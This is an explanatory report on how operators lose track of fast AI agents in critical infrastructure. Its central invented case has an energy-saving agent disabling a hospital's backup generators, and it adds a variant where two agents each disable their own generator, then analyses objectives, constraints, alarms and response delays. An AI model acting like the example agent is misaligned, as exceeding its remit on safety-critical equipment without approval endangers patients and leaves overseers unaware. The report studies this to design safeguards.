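# When operators cannot follow fast, complex AI decisions: risks of human-agent systems, with the example of disabled backup generators

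## The operator, the AI agent and the backup generators

Power systems, aircraft and financial markets run largely on automation, with a human operator who watches it and steps in when needed. The automation may now be an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each one. The operator can supervise an agent only if they can tell what it is doing and can still do something about it. Both are harder when the agent changes hundreds of settings a day for reasons nobody can see.

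A constructed example, set on a hospital campus, shows how the arrangement can fail quietly:

- Day 1: The campus's three emergency generators pass their monthly test.
- Day 3: An AI agent with instructions to cut the campus's energy use takes all three generators out of automatic standby, because an idle generator draws power to keep its engine warm and its battery charged.
- Day 4: The energy dashboard shows a saving. The operator looks at it, sees nothing wrong and moves on. A list of the settings that the agent changed is one click away.
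- Days 8, 15 and 22: A technician on the weekly round sees a warning lamp lit on each generator, supposes that the control room has ordered maintenance, and makes a note in a paper log.
- Day 27: A storm brings down the grid supply. The generators do not start.

This story is invented. It assumes that the agent can change the generators' mode remotely, which a careful hospital might not allow (on some generators a person has to turn a switch by hand). But hospitals do lose their backup power. *Why Do Hospitals Generators Keep Failing*, a ProPublica article written after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, lists earlier failures, all before AI agents were in use, in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, at two San Diego hospitals during a blackout, and in Connecticut during Hurricane Irene.

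### How the generators should start

An emergency generator is an on-site generator that starts automatically when a building's grid supply fails. Much of the automation is in the transfer switch, which connects the building's important circuits to either the grid or the generator. FEMA, the US disaster agency, describes the sequence in its guide to emergency power. The switch detects that normal power has failed and signals the generator to start. It waits until the generator's voltage and frequency are within limits, then moves the circuits across. When the grid supply is back and steady, the switch returns the circuits to the grid, usually after a delay to avoid switching too early.

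US rules for hospitals allow ten seconds to restore power to the circuits most critical for getting people out alive, such as exit lighting. The engine has less time than that to start, because the ten seconds also cover detecting the outage, a deliberate start delay of about one second, and the movement of the transfer switch, as the manufacturer Cummins explains in *10-Second Time to Readiness* (2024). Some equipment cannot tolerate even a short gap and needs batteries; ASPR TRACIE, a US health department service that advises hospitals on emergencies, gives the imaging units in heart catheterization labs as an example. Batteries that work alongside a generator typically last about five minutes, according to FEMA. So on day 27 some of the hospital's most sensitive equipment would stay on at first, then go off too unless somebody had reached the generators and started them by hand.

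The whole sequence depends on the generator's controls being in automatic. In any other position ("not in automatic"), the start signal has no effect, even if the engine is in perfect order. People put generators into this state on purpose and for good reason. OSHA (1996), the US workplace safety regulator, explains in a letter that technicians have to work close to a diesel engine of 4 to 16 cylinders, which could injure them if it started by itself. Locking out the automatic start protects the technician but breaks the ten-second rule for as long as the lock is on. That may be reasonable for an hour, but leaving the lock on for a month is far too risky.

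Forgetting to switch back to automatic appears on lists of common causes of generator failure. Los Angeles County EMS Agency's *Los Angeles County Healthcare Facility Emergency Power Resilience Playbook* (2023) includes wrong control settings among the ten most common causes, and notes that people often turn the automatic setting off during routine maintenance or testing. Healthcare Facilities Today's *How to Avoid Generator Failure in Hospitals* puts checking this setting first in its advice on generators that fail to start. FEMA names the starting battery as the most frequent cause, but the battery is often flat for a similar reason, because somebody left the charger's breaker off after maintenance. Engineers call these latent faults, meaning that they have no visible effect until somebody needs the equipment.

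Taking a generator out of automatic can have a visible effect, since many generators have a lamp for it, but the lamp may not be near the operator. The Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Remote Annunciator Panel Emergency Power Supply* (2019) reproduces the alarms that the 2012 edition of one US health care code requires on a panel at a regular work station. They cover low oil pressure, overheating, low fuel, a failed start and several other conditions, but not a generator that is out of automatic. An older edition of the US military's Unified Facilities Guide Specifications does list a "control switch not in AUTO" alarm for the remote panel. A hospital that followed only the shorter list could therefore have three generators that will not start and no warning on the panel. The Missouri department also forbids substituting a computer monitor for the hard-wired panel, and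 the dashboard in the example is a computer monitor designed to show savings.

### Buildings, grids and time

Emergency generators are different from a grid's operating reserve, which is spare generating capacity that a grid operator keeps ready to replace lost supply. The *Reliability Guideline Operating Reserve Management* from NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, counts running power stations with output to spare, idle ones that can start quickly, and customers who have agreed to cut their use. This reserve serves everyone on the grid, while a hospital's generators serve only the hospital, normally after the grid supply has failed. Switching off those generators does not affect the grid. Losing operating reserve does not itself cut anyone's power, but it makes the next power station failure much harder to absorb.

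Still, nobody notices on an ordinary day if either kind of backup is unavailable. NERC warns that control-room software can count all the unused capacity of running power stations as reserve, although some of it could not be delivered within ten minutes, so an operator can overestimate the reserve even when no AI is involved.

Electrical faults require a response within a fraction of a second. Devices called protection relays provide it by detecting the fault and opening circuit breakers. Maintenance follows a schedule of weeks and months. The Kansas State Fire Marshal's *Fire Fact 082 Generator Testing*, for instance, calls for a weekly inspection and twelve tests a year under load, 20 to 40 days apart, with a simulated cold start and a transfer of all the essential circuits.

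| Time | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to tenths of a second | Protection relays isolate a fault | Equipment alone |
| Up to 10 seconds | An emergency generator takes over life-safety circuits (FEMA) | Equipment alone |
| 10 to 15 minutes | The grid operator calls up reserve and restores the balance of supply and demand (NERC) | People and automatic controls |
| Up to 90 minutes more | The grid operator rebuilds the reserve (NERC) | People and automatic controls |
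| 1 week | A technician inspects the emergency generator (Kansas State Fire Marshal) | People |
| 20 to 40 days | Staff test the generator under load (Kansas State Fire Marshal) | People |

The times in the table range from a millisecond to 40 days, a factor of more than three billion. The agent is near the top because it can change a setting in an instant, while the test that would expose the change is at the bottom. After a pass on day 1, the next test could legally wait until day 41. The agent acted on day 3, so for up to 38 days the hospital's only scheduled protection was the weekly inspection. Inspections found the fault three times, but this made no difference.

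### The human-agent system

The operator, the agent and the equipment they act on make up a human-agent system. Treating them as one system is useful because a failure may not come from any single part. The hospital's engines were sound, its transfer switches sent their signals, and its agent cut energy use as instructed.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four ways of dividing control between people and AI in critical infrastructure. An AI system can act with no routine human involvement, which they consider suitable for jobs such as balancing a grid within milliseconds, where people are too slow. It can act by itself while a person watches and may override it. It can be required to get a person's approval before acting. Or it can work by itself within goals and limits that people set in advance. The paper is an argument based on existing research,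 law and technical standards, not an experiment, but its categories fit the hospital well. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend that a person watch with the power to override during steady, everyday operation, and that a person approve in advance any decision where a mistake could do major harm. Trimming a hospital's electricity use looks like everyday operation, but disabling its generators belongs with the decisions that need approval. The campus had no way to notice that the agent had crossed from one to the other.

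Data on large power grids now arrive too fast and in too great a volume for human operators to handle alone, according to *The Promise and Peril of AI in the Power Grid* (Arciniegas Rueda, van Soest and Park, 2024). This is a fair reason to use AI, but it also means that an operator cannot supervise the agent by redoing its work, and has to rely on summaries, alarms and samples.

Automation also makes redundancy less effective when one agent controls every backup. CISA (2023), the US agency for infrastructure security, advises sites that need greater resilience to have at least two independent power sources, so that no single failure can take out both. Three generators protect a hospital well against one bad engine, but not against an agent that sends the same command to all three. A forgetful technician would probably have disabled them one at a time.

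### Four questions of opacity

Opacity is the operator's inability to tell what the agent did, why it did it, what it will do next, or what the consequences will be. These questions are separate, so different people on the hospital campus could each know the answer to one but not the others.

The technician can see that all three generators are out of automatic, but not why, because the lamp would look the same if a contractor had turned the switches. The technician also cannot tell whether anybody plans to put the generators back in automatic, or whether the hospital has hired a temporary one in the meantime.

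The operator knows why the agent changes settings, having told it to cut energy use. But the same reason applies to every change, so it does little to help the operator find out which of several hundred settings the agent changed on day 3, which it will change tonight, and whether any of these changes matter.

Predicting what the agent will do is a separate skill. A night supervisor who has watched the agent for months might know that it will shut down a certain chiller at ten tonight, as it does every weeknight. But the supervisor may not know why it shuts it down at ten, what else it changed that day, or whether a room full of medicines will be too warm by morning.

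The campus's electrical engineer could immediately explain what happens if the grid fails while a generator is out of automatic mode. But nobody has told the engineer that all three generators are in that state, how they got there, or whether the agent will do anything else to them.

Combining the technician's observation with the engineer's knowledge makes the danger obvious, even if neither of them knows the agent's reasons. A truthful line on the dashboard, such as "standby consumption reduced", would have told the operator why energy use had fallen and might even have made the saving look more trustworthy. The agent's reasons become important when correcting the problem, because if the technician simply turns the switches back, the instruction to save energy still stands and the agent may well take the generators out of automatic again the same night.

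### Three sources of harm

The agent's action on day 3 reduced energy use, as its instructions required. It was still an error, because the hospital also needed working generators, which nobody had specified in those instructions. The people who set up the agent share responsibility for the error.

The operator erred a day later by accepting the saving without opening the list of changes. How harshly to judge this is debatable. The line that stands out in hindsight was one among hundreds that day, and the screen shown before the list gave no cause for suspicion.

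The events of days 8, 15 and 22 were a coordination failure, meaning harm that arises because people or agents act on different understandings of the situation, though each may act sensibly on its own. The technician thought the lamps indicated planned maintenance, as they usually do. The control room heard nothing from the technician and assumed the generators were fine.

Coordination failures of this kind have killed people even where no AI was involved. The Los Angeles County EMS Agency playbook describes a patient at a west coast hospital who died during emergency surgery when a generator that supplied the operating room failed in the middle of a test. The fault was mechanical, but it happened during surgery because the hospital's engineers had not made a final check with the surgical department before starting the test. The playbook's author was an expert witness in the lawsuit that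 followed, and so was close to the case but not necessarily neutral. The playbook recommends warning clinical staff at least a day ahead and confirming with surgery immediately before the test.

In the constructed example, correcting any one of the three would have prevented the harm, so there is no sensible way to say what percentage of it the agent caused. But the remedies are not interchangeable. A better agent would have left the generators alone, but it would not help if a contractor forgot to turn a switch back. A phone call from the technician to the control room on day 8 would have caught either mistake.

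## How an energy-saving objective leads to disabled generators

The agent on the hospital campus did not malfunction. It searched for equipment that used electricity but produced nothing, and a standby generator fits that description almost every day.

### What a generator uses while it waits

A diesel engine ignites its fuel by compressing air until it is hot enough, which is hard to do in a cold engine. Backup generators have no glow plugs and get no time to warm up, according to Southern California Edison's *Air Source Heat Pump for Preheating of Emergency Diesel Backup Generators* (2009), because they have to deliver full power as soon as they reach full speed. An electric heater therefore keeps the engine's coolant at about 100°F (38°C) day and night. The battery charger and test runs also use energy, but the heater is the part utilities have measured.

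Southern California Edison recorded 4.2 to 4.8 kilowatts of heating on each of three generators rated at 1.75 megawatts. One of them stood in an outdoor enclosure in inland southern California, and its heaters ran almost continuously from mid-July to late August. Anyone looking for wasted energy at that site would list the heaters, because they were running outdoors in summer.

Measurements elsewhere are similar. Huestis (2014), in *Forced Circulation Engine Generator Block Heater Energy Performance Assessment*, found that heating drew at most about 4.4 kilowatts per generator at a data centre. In tests at five sites around Spokane, Washington, reported in Westra's *Heating Emergency Power System Engines with Heat Pumps*, heat pumps cut heating energy by 78%, or 22,463 kWh a year per generator. The original heaters must therefore have used about 29,000 kWh a year each. Small generators need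 less. E3TNW's *Energy Efficient Stationary Engine Block Heater* reports 8,560 kWh a year for a 60-kilowatt generator's heater. Most of these heaters use more electricity over their lifetime than their generators produce, according to *Start Your Engines*, a leaflet promoting more efficient heaters from BPA, a US federal power agency.

A heat pump saves about three quarters of this electricity, but switching the heater off saves all of it, so an agent whose only objective is to save energy has no reason to choose the heat pump.

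### How often generators fail

Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket (2020), in *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security*, worked out for US military bases how far anyone can rely on a single generator. They multiply three terms to get the chance R that it carries its building through an outage of t hours:

R(t) = A × (1 − F) × e^(−t/M)

A is availability, the chance that the generator is in service when the outage begins. F is the chance that it then fails to start, and M is the average number of hours it runs before breaking down.

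| | Well maintained | Neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Availability, A | 99.98% | 99.84% |
| Chance of a failed start, F | 0.13% | 1.65% |
| Average running time before a breakdown, M | 1,662 hours | 61 hours |
| Chance of lasting through a 12-hour outage, R | about 99% | about 80% |

The 0.13% figure is uncertain. It is based on 44 failed starts among 239 generators, but the logs recorded the number of attempted starts for only 35 of them. Marqusee and colleagues applied the average for those 35 to the rest, an estimate they call crude. The figures for neglected generators come mainly from one survey in Hong Kong. Generators at US nuclear power stations, which are mostly much larger, fall in between, at 0.66%.

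Taking a generator out of automatic does not change F or M, but it sets A to zero. A normally causes the least trouble, since an availability of 99.98% means that a generator is out of service for about two hours a year. The agent put all three of the hospital's generators out of service for 24 days, or 576 hours. Because A is multiplied by the other terms, the product was zero during that time, regardless of the quality of the engines.

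Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *The role of NFPA 110 and its interaction with other codes* explains that US codes call a backup system Type 10 if it restores power within ten seconds and Type M if someone has to start it by hand. In effect, the agent converted a Type 10 system into a Type M system without telling the people who would have to start it.

### The objective with and without the loss

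An optimiser with instructions to cut the cost of energy looks for the settings x that give the lowest value of

C(x) = p × E(x)

where p is the price of electricity and E(x) is the energy that the campus uses in a year. A generator on standby adds to E and reduces nothing, so switching it off always lowers C. The arithmetic contains no mistake for a better optimiser to correct. A better optimiser would simply find the generators sooner.

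Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who give a machine a purpose should be sure it is the one they really want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, lists negative side effects as one of five research problems and gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase because it is in the robot's path. The generators are a worse case because the hospital's agent saves energy by disabling them and so has a reason to look for more, while the robot gains nothing from breaking the vase. The 2016 paper also discusses penalising an agent for changing its surroundings too much, but disabling an idle generator causes little measurable change until the grid fails.

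Including the loss from a failed start gives a longer objective:

C(x) = p × E(x) + w × n × q(x) × L

In this objective, n is the number of outages the agent expects in a year, q(x) is the chance that an outage leaves the hospital without backup because the generators do not start, and L is the loss when that happens. The designers choose the weight w, where 1 counts the loss in full and 0 restores the original objective.

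The electricity price and number of outages are US averages. Commercial customers paid an average of 14.47 cents per kWh in August 2026, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). The agency's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025) reports an average of 1.5 interruptions per customer in 2024, with 4.4 in Hawaii and fewer than one in Massachusetts.

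No source gives a standard figure for L, so the calculation below assumes $1 million per failure. Confluence Health reported that when a storm cut power to a hospital on December 17, 2025, the generators started late and intermittently, and staff paused surgeries and some appointments. Wardon's *Utah Hospital Outage Highlights Backup Power and Resiliency Challenges* describes a worse failure at Intermountain Medical Center, which had no power for nearly two hours, diverted ambulances and transferred patients, including five infants and six women in labour. The $1 million figure is probably low, because the U.S. Department of Transportation values each death prevented at $14.2 million, so one death in every 14 failures would alone average about $1 million per failure.

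| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heating power per generator | 4.6 kW, all year | Average measured by Southern California Edison; assumes the heaters never switch off |
| Price of electricity, p | $0.1447 per kWh | U.S. Energy Information Administration |
| Outages per year, n | 1.5 | U.S. Energy Information Administration |
| Chance of no backup, generators in automatic | Under 0.5% | Calculated from Marqusee and colleagues, supposing the hospital needs all three |
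| Chance of no backup, generators out of automatic | 100% | Assumes that nobody starts them by hand in time |
| Loss per failure, L | $1 million | Assumption |

The three heaters use about 121,000 kWh a year, which costs $17,500. Disabling the generators saves this money only if taking a generator out of automatic also turns off its heater, which depends on the wiring. The expected loss from failed starts is less than $7,000 a year with the generators in automatic and $1.5 million with all three disabled. The agent therefore adds about $85 of expected loss for every dollar it saves. In the 24 days before the storm, it saved the hospital about $1,150.

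The agent's choice is still wrong when the inputs change. At $1 million per failure, disabling the generators would pay only if the hospital lost its normal supply less often than about once in 57 years. Hospitals also lose power through faults in their own wiring, which a fire official thought was the likely cause in the Utah case. Grid statistics do not count these outages.

In a milder case, the agent switches off the heaters but leaves the generators in automatic. Southern California Edison quotes an engine manufacturer's advice that every generator with automatic starting should have a heater, but this case is harder to calculate because none of the reliability data includes a failure rate for cold engines. The saving disappears if the chance of having no backup rises by 1.2 percentage points. By comparison, the rate of failed starts for a single generator is 1.5 percentage points higher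 when it is neglected than when it is well maintained.

### Penalties and hard constraints

The weight w turns the loss into a penalty that the agent can trade off against savings. The weight does not have to be accurate, because keeping all three generators in automatic scores better than disabling them whenever w is more than $17,500 divided by $1.5 million, or about 1.2%. Even if the designers undervalued the loss by a factor of 80, the agent would still reject the choice it made on day 3.

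The penalty is a product, so it is zero when the agent estimates n as zero, even if w is raised to 10 or 1,000 and L is perfectly accurate. The penalty is also zero if the agent believes that a generator will start even when it is not in automatic mode.

The penalty has another weakness, even when every estimate is right. The agent can disable some of the three generators and keep the rest. Suppose any one of them could carry the hospital's critical circuits. A single well-maintained generator is out of service or fails to start in about 0.15% of outages, which makes an expected loss of $2,250 a year. Keeping a second one warm would remove nearly all of that loss but would cost $5,800 in electricity. An agent with w set to exactly 1 would therefore disable two generators and keep one. If the remaining generator had been neglected, the expected loss would be $27,000, far more than the cost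 of keeping a second one warm. The hospital's redundancy would therefore depend on a failure rate that its source describes as crude.

Under a hard constraint, the agent still minimises p × E(x), but it may consider only settings that keep every emergency generator in automatic mode, heated and charged, unless a person has approved maintenance. The constraint does not depend on n, q or L, so a wrong estimate of any of them cannot loosen it. The ten-second rule is already a hard constraint, since the limit stays the same however much electricity a slower start would save.

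Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, goes further and proposes that engineers write requirements, such as a minimum number of minutes of backup power, as equations. The AI system would have to prove that its actions meet these requirements under all the conditions in a mathematical model of the site, and a separate program would check the proof before anyone used the system. Dalrymple, who directs a UK government research programme on this approach, wrote in June 2025 that its teams were still developing the mathematical languages the approach needs. The proof holds only while the site matches the model, so operators would have to keep checking that it does.

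Constraints can also cause harm. Dalrymple gives the example of engineers who find that an AI system shuts down a power station at times of high demand and add a rule against it, which then blocks a necessary emergency shutdown. On the hospital campus, a constraint with no exception for maintenance would leave technicians working next to an engine that could start by itself. A constraint can also be too narrow. If the rule covers only the automatic setting, an agent can obey it and still let all three engines go cold. Some energy optimisers in use have built-in limits, and the section on safeguards discusses how well those work.

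### Other routes to the same result

The agent in the example had an objective with the loss missing. Other agents could disable the same generators for different reasons.

The heater is a separate electrical device, and the campus equipment list might mislabel it as "auxiliary heater, plant room 2". An agent with a strict rule about generators would then switch it off without breaking the rule. The generator would stay in automatic, so the warning lamp that the technician saw would not light. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hidden infeasibility" for cases where a real-world limit is missing from both an AI system's data and its objective. The paper offers a framework and no experiment, but it argues that repairing only the data or only the objective is not enough. That applies here because a correct penalty for disabling a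 generator has no effect on equipment that the agent has recorded as a room heater.

**Outages missing from the data.** An agent may estimate n from the campus's own records. If outages arrive at random at the national average of 1.5 a year, a month of records has an 88% chance of containing none, and a year of records has a 22% chance. The records may even make disabling a generator look safe. People sometimes forget to switch a generator back to automatic after maintenance, so a campus could easily have months of data in which a generator was disabled and nothing bad happened.

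A vague instruction can lead an agent to disable backup generators. An operator might tell an agent built on a language model to "turn off anything that is just sitting on standby". Household energy advice uses "standby" for devices that waste electricity when not in use, such as a television left on standby overnight, but a generator on standby is ready to start. The operator would not think of the generators as part of the request, and so would not exclude them. Because the instruction is not a formula, it also has no weight to adjust. Household agents in simulations have cut critical loads, as the section on simulated grids describes.

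Suppose the hospital and a research building next door each have one generator, large enough for the critical circuits of both, and a cable that lets either supply the other. A separate agent manages each building. Both agents' objectives include the full loss from an outage, and both agents use the correct outage rate. The hospital's agent calculates that, with the neighbour's generator in place, disabling its own would add only $2,250 a year in expected losses and save $5,800. The neighbour's agent makes the same calculation about the hospital's generator. If both disable their generators on the same night, neither building has any backup, and the expected loss is $1.5 million a year.

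This coordination failure depends more on the assumed numbers than the original example does. Counting breakdowns during a 12-hour outage as well as failed starts would raise the $2,250 to about $13,000, and both agents would keep their generators enabled. If outages were shorter or rarer, both agents would disable their generators again.

### Would a more capable agent know better?

Any current language model can explain why a hospital needs emergency generators. Given the vague instruction, a capable agent would probably leave them alone, or at least ask first, because the operator's meaning is obvious to anyone who knows what the equipment is for.

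General knowledge would also help with the outages missing from the local records, provided that the agent lets it override those records. The national average is public, and a rough figure is enough. If the agent counts the loss in full, any estimate above one outage in 57 years would stop it from disabling all three generators.

The wrong label is a harder problem, because an agent can know all about generators without knowing that a particular heater belongs to one. It could find out from the heater's operating pattern, since one heater in the Southern California Edison study ran almost continuously and shut down only during the monthly generator test. But the agent would have to look for such a clue among several hundred settings before taking a saving that is available immediately. It is easier for a person to correct the equipment list.

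Whether an agent's knowledge protects the generators depends on how the agent uses it. An agent that tries to work out what the hospital wants would use it to protect them. A numerical optimiser uses it to predict the effects of its actions, then ranks those effects by its objective. It could predict the blackout perfectly and still rank disabling the generators first, because the objective C(x) = p × E(x) includes no term for a blackout. Xiao and colleagues argue that better optimisation of a flawed problem only refines the flawed solution.

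Greater capability would help least in the case of the two agents, because both already understand outages, generators and the consequences of failure, and each calculates correctly from what it can see. Neither knows what the other will do next, and the other may not have decided yet. They would need a shared record in which the hospital's agent can reserve the neighbour's generator, and a rule that nobody may switch off a generator that someone else has reserved.

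## How delay turns an error into harm

The agent's error on day 3 harmed nobody for 24 days. During that time, anyone with access to the generators could have undone it by turning three switches. After the storm cut off the grid supply, turning the same switches could only limit the damage, because the lights had already gone out.

### Delay and window

The intervention window, W, is the time between a harmful action and the moment when it becomes too late to prevent the harm. The intervention delay, D, is the time that the operator needs to respond. It has four parts:

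D = T(notice) + T(understand) + T(decide) + T(act)

The operator prevents the harm only if D is shorter than W. The parts of D add up, so deciding in two seconds helps little if the walk to the generator takes ten minutes. If nobody notices the error, the other three parts never begin.

D and W both vary, so the risk is the probability that D exceeds W. The NRC, the US nuclear power regulator, similarly estimates how likely a task is to take longer than the time available. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes the method, which combines the range of times that crews need with the range of times they might have.

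Control room crews' response times vary widely. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, reports that they fit a lognormal distribution, in which most responses are fairly quick and a few are very slow. One response in 20 can take more than six times as long as the median, though Chang considers a factor of two more reasonable for long tasks.

Suppose the median delay is 5 minutes and the window is 10. If delays vary by a factor of two, 5% of responses come too late, and if they vary by a factor of six, 26% do. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability from the Convolution* (2024) warns that single estimates can hide this kind of risk.

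Chang also points to two gaps in the data, and both affect the hospital. There are few measured times for tasks done outside control rooms, as work on the generators would be. There is also little information on how the available time varies, and at the hospital that time depends on the weather.

A response can be timely and still be wrong. The NRC method therefore includes a separate estimate for mistakes in detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. The hospital's technician noticed the warning lamps five days after the agent's action, but misunderstood them and told nobody.

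### Two clocks at the hospital

The delay at the hospital had two stages, which need different remedies. In the first, the error stayed hidden from the time the agent disabled the generators until the grid supply failed. The second was the outage that followed.

The hidden clock ran for 24 days, but nobody could have known that in advance. If outages arrive at random at the US average of 1.5 a year, the chance that one arrives before anybody finds the fault depends on how long finding it takes:

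| Time until somebody finds and corrects the fault | Chance that an outage comes first |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.02% |
| 1 day | 0.4% |
| 5 days (the technician's first visit) | 2% |
| 38 days (the latest date for the next test) | 14% |
| 1 year | 78% |

The hospital was unlucky, since the chance of an outage within 24 days was only about 9%. The risk grew mainly because nobody noticed the error, and the table shows that the speed of the fix matters little by comparison. If the technician had phoned the control room on day 8 and the staff had then taken three hours to put the generators back in automatic mode, those three hours would have added about 0.05 percentage points to the risk.

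People notice problems more reliably when a procedure tells them where to look. Chang describes a training exercise in which 14 nuclear crews had to detect that a cooling pump had stopped. One crew missed it, although no alarms had been lit just before and nothing else competed for their attention. In the wider training records, crews that missed a signal had mostly been relying on their own alertness rather than a written procedure. The hospital's operator also had to rely on alertness, because no procedure required anyone to open the list of changes.

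Operators notice a power outage immediately, but they have only ten seconds to restore exit lighting and about five minutes to restore power to equipment on batteries. Suppose the control room needs one minute to realise that no generator has started, three to find out why, one to decide what to do and six to get someone to the switches. These are guesses, but they add up to 11 minutes, and even if every step took half as long, the operators would miss the five-minute deadline. No amount of practice would let them meet the ten-second one.

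| Remedy | Effect on the hidden clock | Effect on the outage clock |
|---|---|---|
| "Not in automatic" alarm in the control room | Cuts noticing from weeks to minutes | Saves some time on diagnosis |
| Rule that technicians phone in every warning lamp | Cuts noticing to a week at most | None |
| Check of every generator when a storm is forecast | Finds the fault before a likely outage | None |
| Remote control that returns generators to automatic | Saves minutes out of days | Removes the walk, but is still too slow for exit lighting |
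| Larger batteries | None | Lengthens the window |

### When alerts pile up

An alarm in the control room is useful only once the operator gets to it. Suppose that one operator reviews alerts in the order they arrive and takes 3 minutes over each on average, so that the operator can finish μ = 20 an hour. If λ alerts arrive per hour, the average time from an alert to the end of its review is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

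| Alerts per hour | Share of time the operator is busy | Average time from alert to finished review | Chance that it takes over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 8% |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes | 29% |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 61% |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 78% |
| 20 or more | 100% | Keeps growing | Approaches 100% |

Going from 10 alerts an hour to 18 increases the work by 80% but makes the average alert wait five times as long for an answer. At 18 alerts an hour, the operator still has six minutes free each hour, so a manager looking at the workload might think the staffing was about right.

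The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random and independently, that review times vary widely (many short, a few long), and that the operator never takes a break. If every review took exactly 3 minutes, the delay at 18 alerts an hour would be about 17 minutes instead of 30. But real alerts tend to come in bursts, because one fault can set off many alarms, and bursts make the queue longer. The formula also leaves out triage. An operator who handles urgent alerts first will get to those sooner, but must understand something about each alert to tell which are urgent.

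A second operator working from the same queue would cut the 30 minutes to less than 4. With one operator, halving the alerts to 9 an hour would cut it to about five and a half minutes. If the alerts stayed at 18 an hour but each review took 2 minutes, each alert would take 5 minutes from start to finish. But faster reviews are dangerous, since the operator missed the generators on day 4 by giving the dashboard only a quick look.

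Reviewing everything the agent does is out of the question. At 3 minutes each, 300 changes a day would take 15 hours.

### Cascades and damage that cannot be undone

Some actions cause harm immediately, leaving no time to correct them, while others can be undone for a while and then suddenly cannot. *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics*, by Anghel, Werley and Motter, simulates a power grid with this second kind of limit. An operator who sees an overloaded power line can switch it off and reconnect it later. If the operator misses the overload, the line overheats and fails, and a crew has to repair it. In the paper's experiments, the average repair time is set to eight hours.

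The time to correct an error can also run out because one failure causes others, which is called a cascading failure. When a power line disconnects, its current moves to other lines almost at once. If one of those lines cannot carry the extra current, it disconnects too, and so on.

In one of Anghel and colleagues' examples, four high-voltage lines fail in a grid that supplies about 2,000 megawatts, which leaves four other lines overloaded by 8% to 20%. If the operator does nothing, the two worst overloaded lines disconnect after 3.6 hours. The remaining failures take another 38 minutes, and customers lose 974 megawatts. An operator who promptly cuts some customers' supply limits the loss to 108 megawatts, and one who also adjusts the power stations limits it to 73. Demand is constant and no other line disconnects in the first 3.6 hours, so either response should work at any point until then.

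Cascades also start slowly in other models. *A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies* (2016) calls this slow start the latent period, when the grid still serves at least 95% of demand and an operator may be able to stop the cascade. The period lengthens in proportion to the spare capacity of the lines. An energy or cost optimiser that runs lines closer to their limits would therefore shorten the time people have to correct its mistakes.

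The latent period is hard to recognise. *Optimal adaptive control of cascading power grid failures* (2010) describes a large simulated cascade in which more than 1,800 lines had failed after five rounds, but the grid was still serving 93% of demand. An operator whose main display showed customers served would have seen little to worry about.

### How much delay costs in simulated grids

How much harm a slow operator causes depends on whether failures spread. In *The Impact of Operators' Performance in the Reliability of Cyber-Physical Power Distribution*, Bessani, Fanucchi and colleagues (2016) simulated a small local network of 42 customers where failures do not spread. The average customer spends 0.95 hours a year without power if the operator responds instantly, and 1.14 hours, or 19% more, if the operator takes an hour on average. Each extra minute of response time adds about the same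 amount of outage time. Bessani and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the network, where failures are rare enough that the operator always finishes handling one before the next occurs. They warn that in a large system, new failures would arrive while the operator was still deciding, which is the queue problem described earlier.

*Reliability Analysis of Electric Power Systems Using an Object-oriented Hybrid Modeling Approach* (Schläpfer, Kessler and Kröger, 2012) simulates a heavily loaded grid with three control areas, where failures spread. An overloaded line triggers an alarm, and the operators need time to work out a solution. If the line connects two areas, the operators first spend two minutes contacting each other. If they respond after 30 minutes instead of 15, customers lose about 26% more energy when the grid splits apart. A response after five hours still reduces this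 loss by about 30%.

The five-hour result is probably too optimistic. The model leaves out line heating, so a line that survives the start of an overload can carry it indefinitely unless the flow rises. The grid model of Anghel and colleagues includes heating, and in it a response after five hours would have come about 45 minutes after the blackout.

Schläpfer and colleagues also modelled the Swiss high-voltage grid. In the model, a 15-minute operator response prevented a large share of the blackouts above 200 megawatts. Big blackouts usually needed a long chain of line failures, which gave the operator more chances to step in. They do not claim that the model measures how reliable the real grid is.

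In these models, the operator eventually does the right thing, however slowly. *Impacts of Operators' Behavior on Reliability of Power Grids during Cascading Failures*, by Wang, Rahnamay-Naeini and colleagues, allows for operator error. It uses a method from the nuclear industry that starts from one error in every 100 diagnoses and multiplies this rate according to the circumstances. Barely enough time multiplies it by 10, and extreme stress by 5, so an operator under both gets half of all diagnoses wrong. As more lines fail, the operator has less time and more stress, makes more errors, and so becomes less likely to stop the cascade.

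Wang and colleagues tested this on a standard model grid with 186 lines. When demand was 75% of generating capacity and operators made no errors, very large blackouts were extremely rare. Adding human error made them far more common. At 90%, large blackouts were common even when operators made no errors. With wider safety margins, they stayed rare even when human error was included. The researchers themselves chose how strongly an error affects the cascade at each stage, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. The same is true of the other simulations, none of which includes an AI agent.

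### Acting fast without understanding

*Power Grid Vulnerability to Geographically Correlated Failures* (2012) gives a reason to doubt that operators should always act as early as possible. It simulates a cascade that starts near San Diego and calculates the best way to stop it by cutting demand and generation at a chosen moment. The cascade runs in rounds, which have no fixed length in minutes.

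| Round in which the operator acts | Share of demand still served at the end |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 20 | 41% |
| 40 | 38% |
| Never | 34% |

Acting in round 1 was worse than doing nothing, probably because the action had to stop the cascade completely. In round 1 that meant cutting enough demand to remove every overload, even on lines the grid could have managed without.

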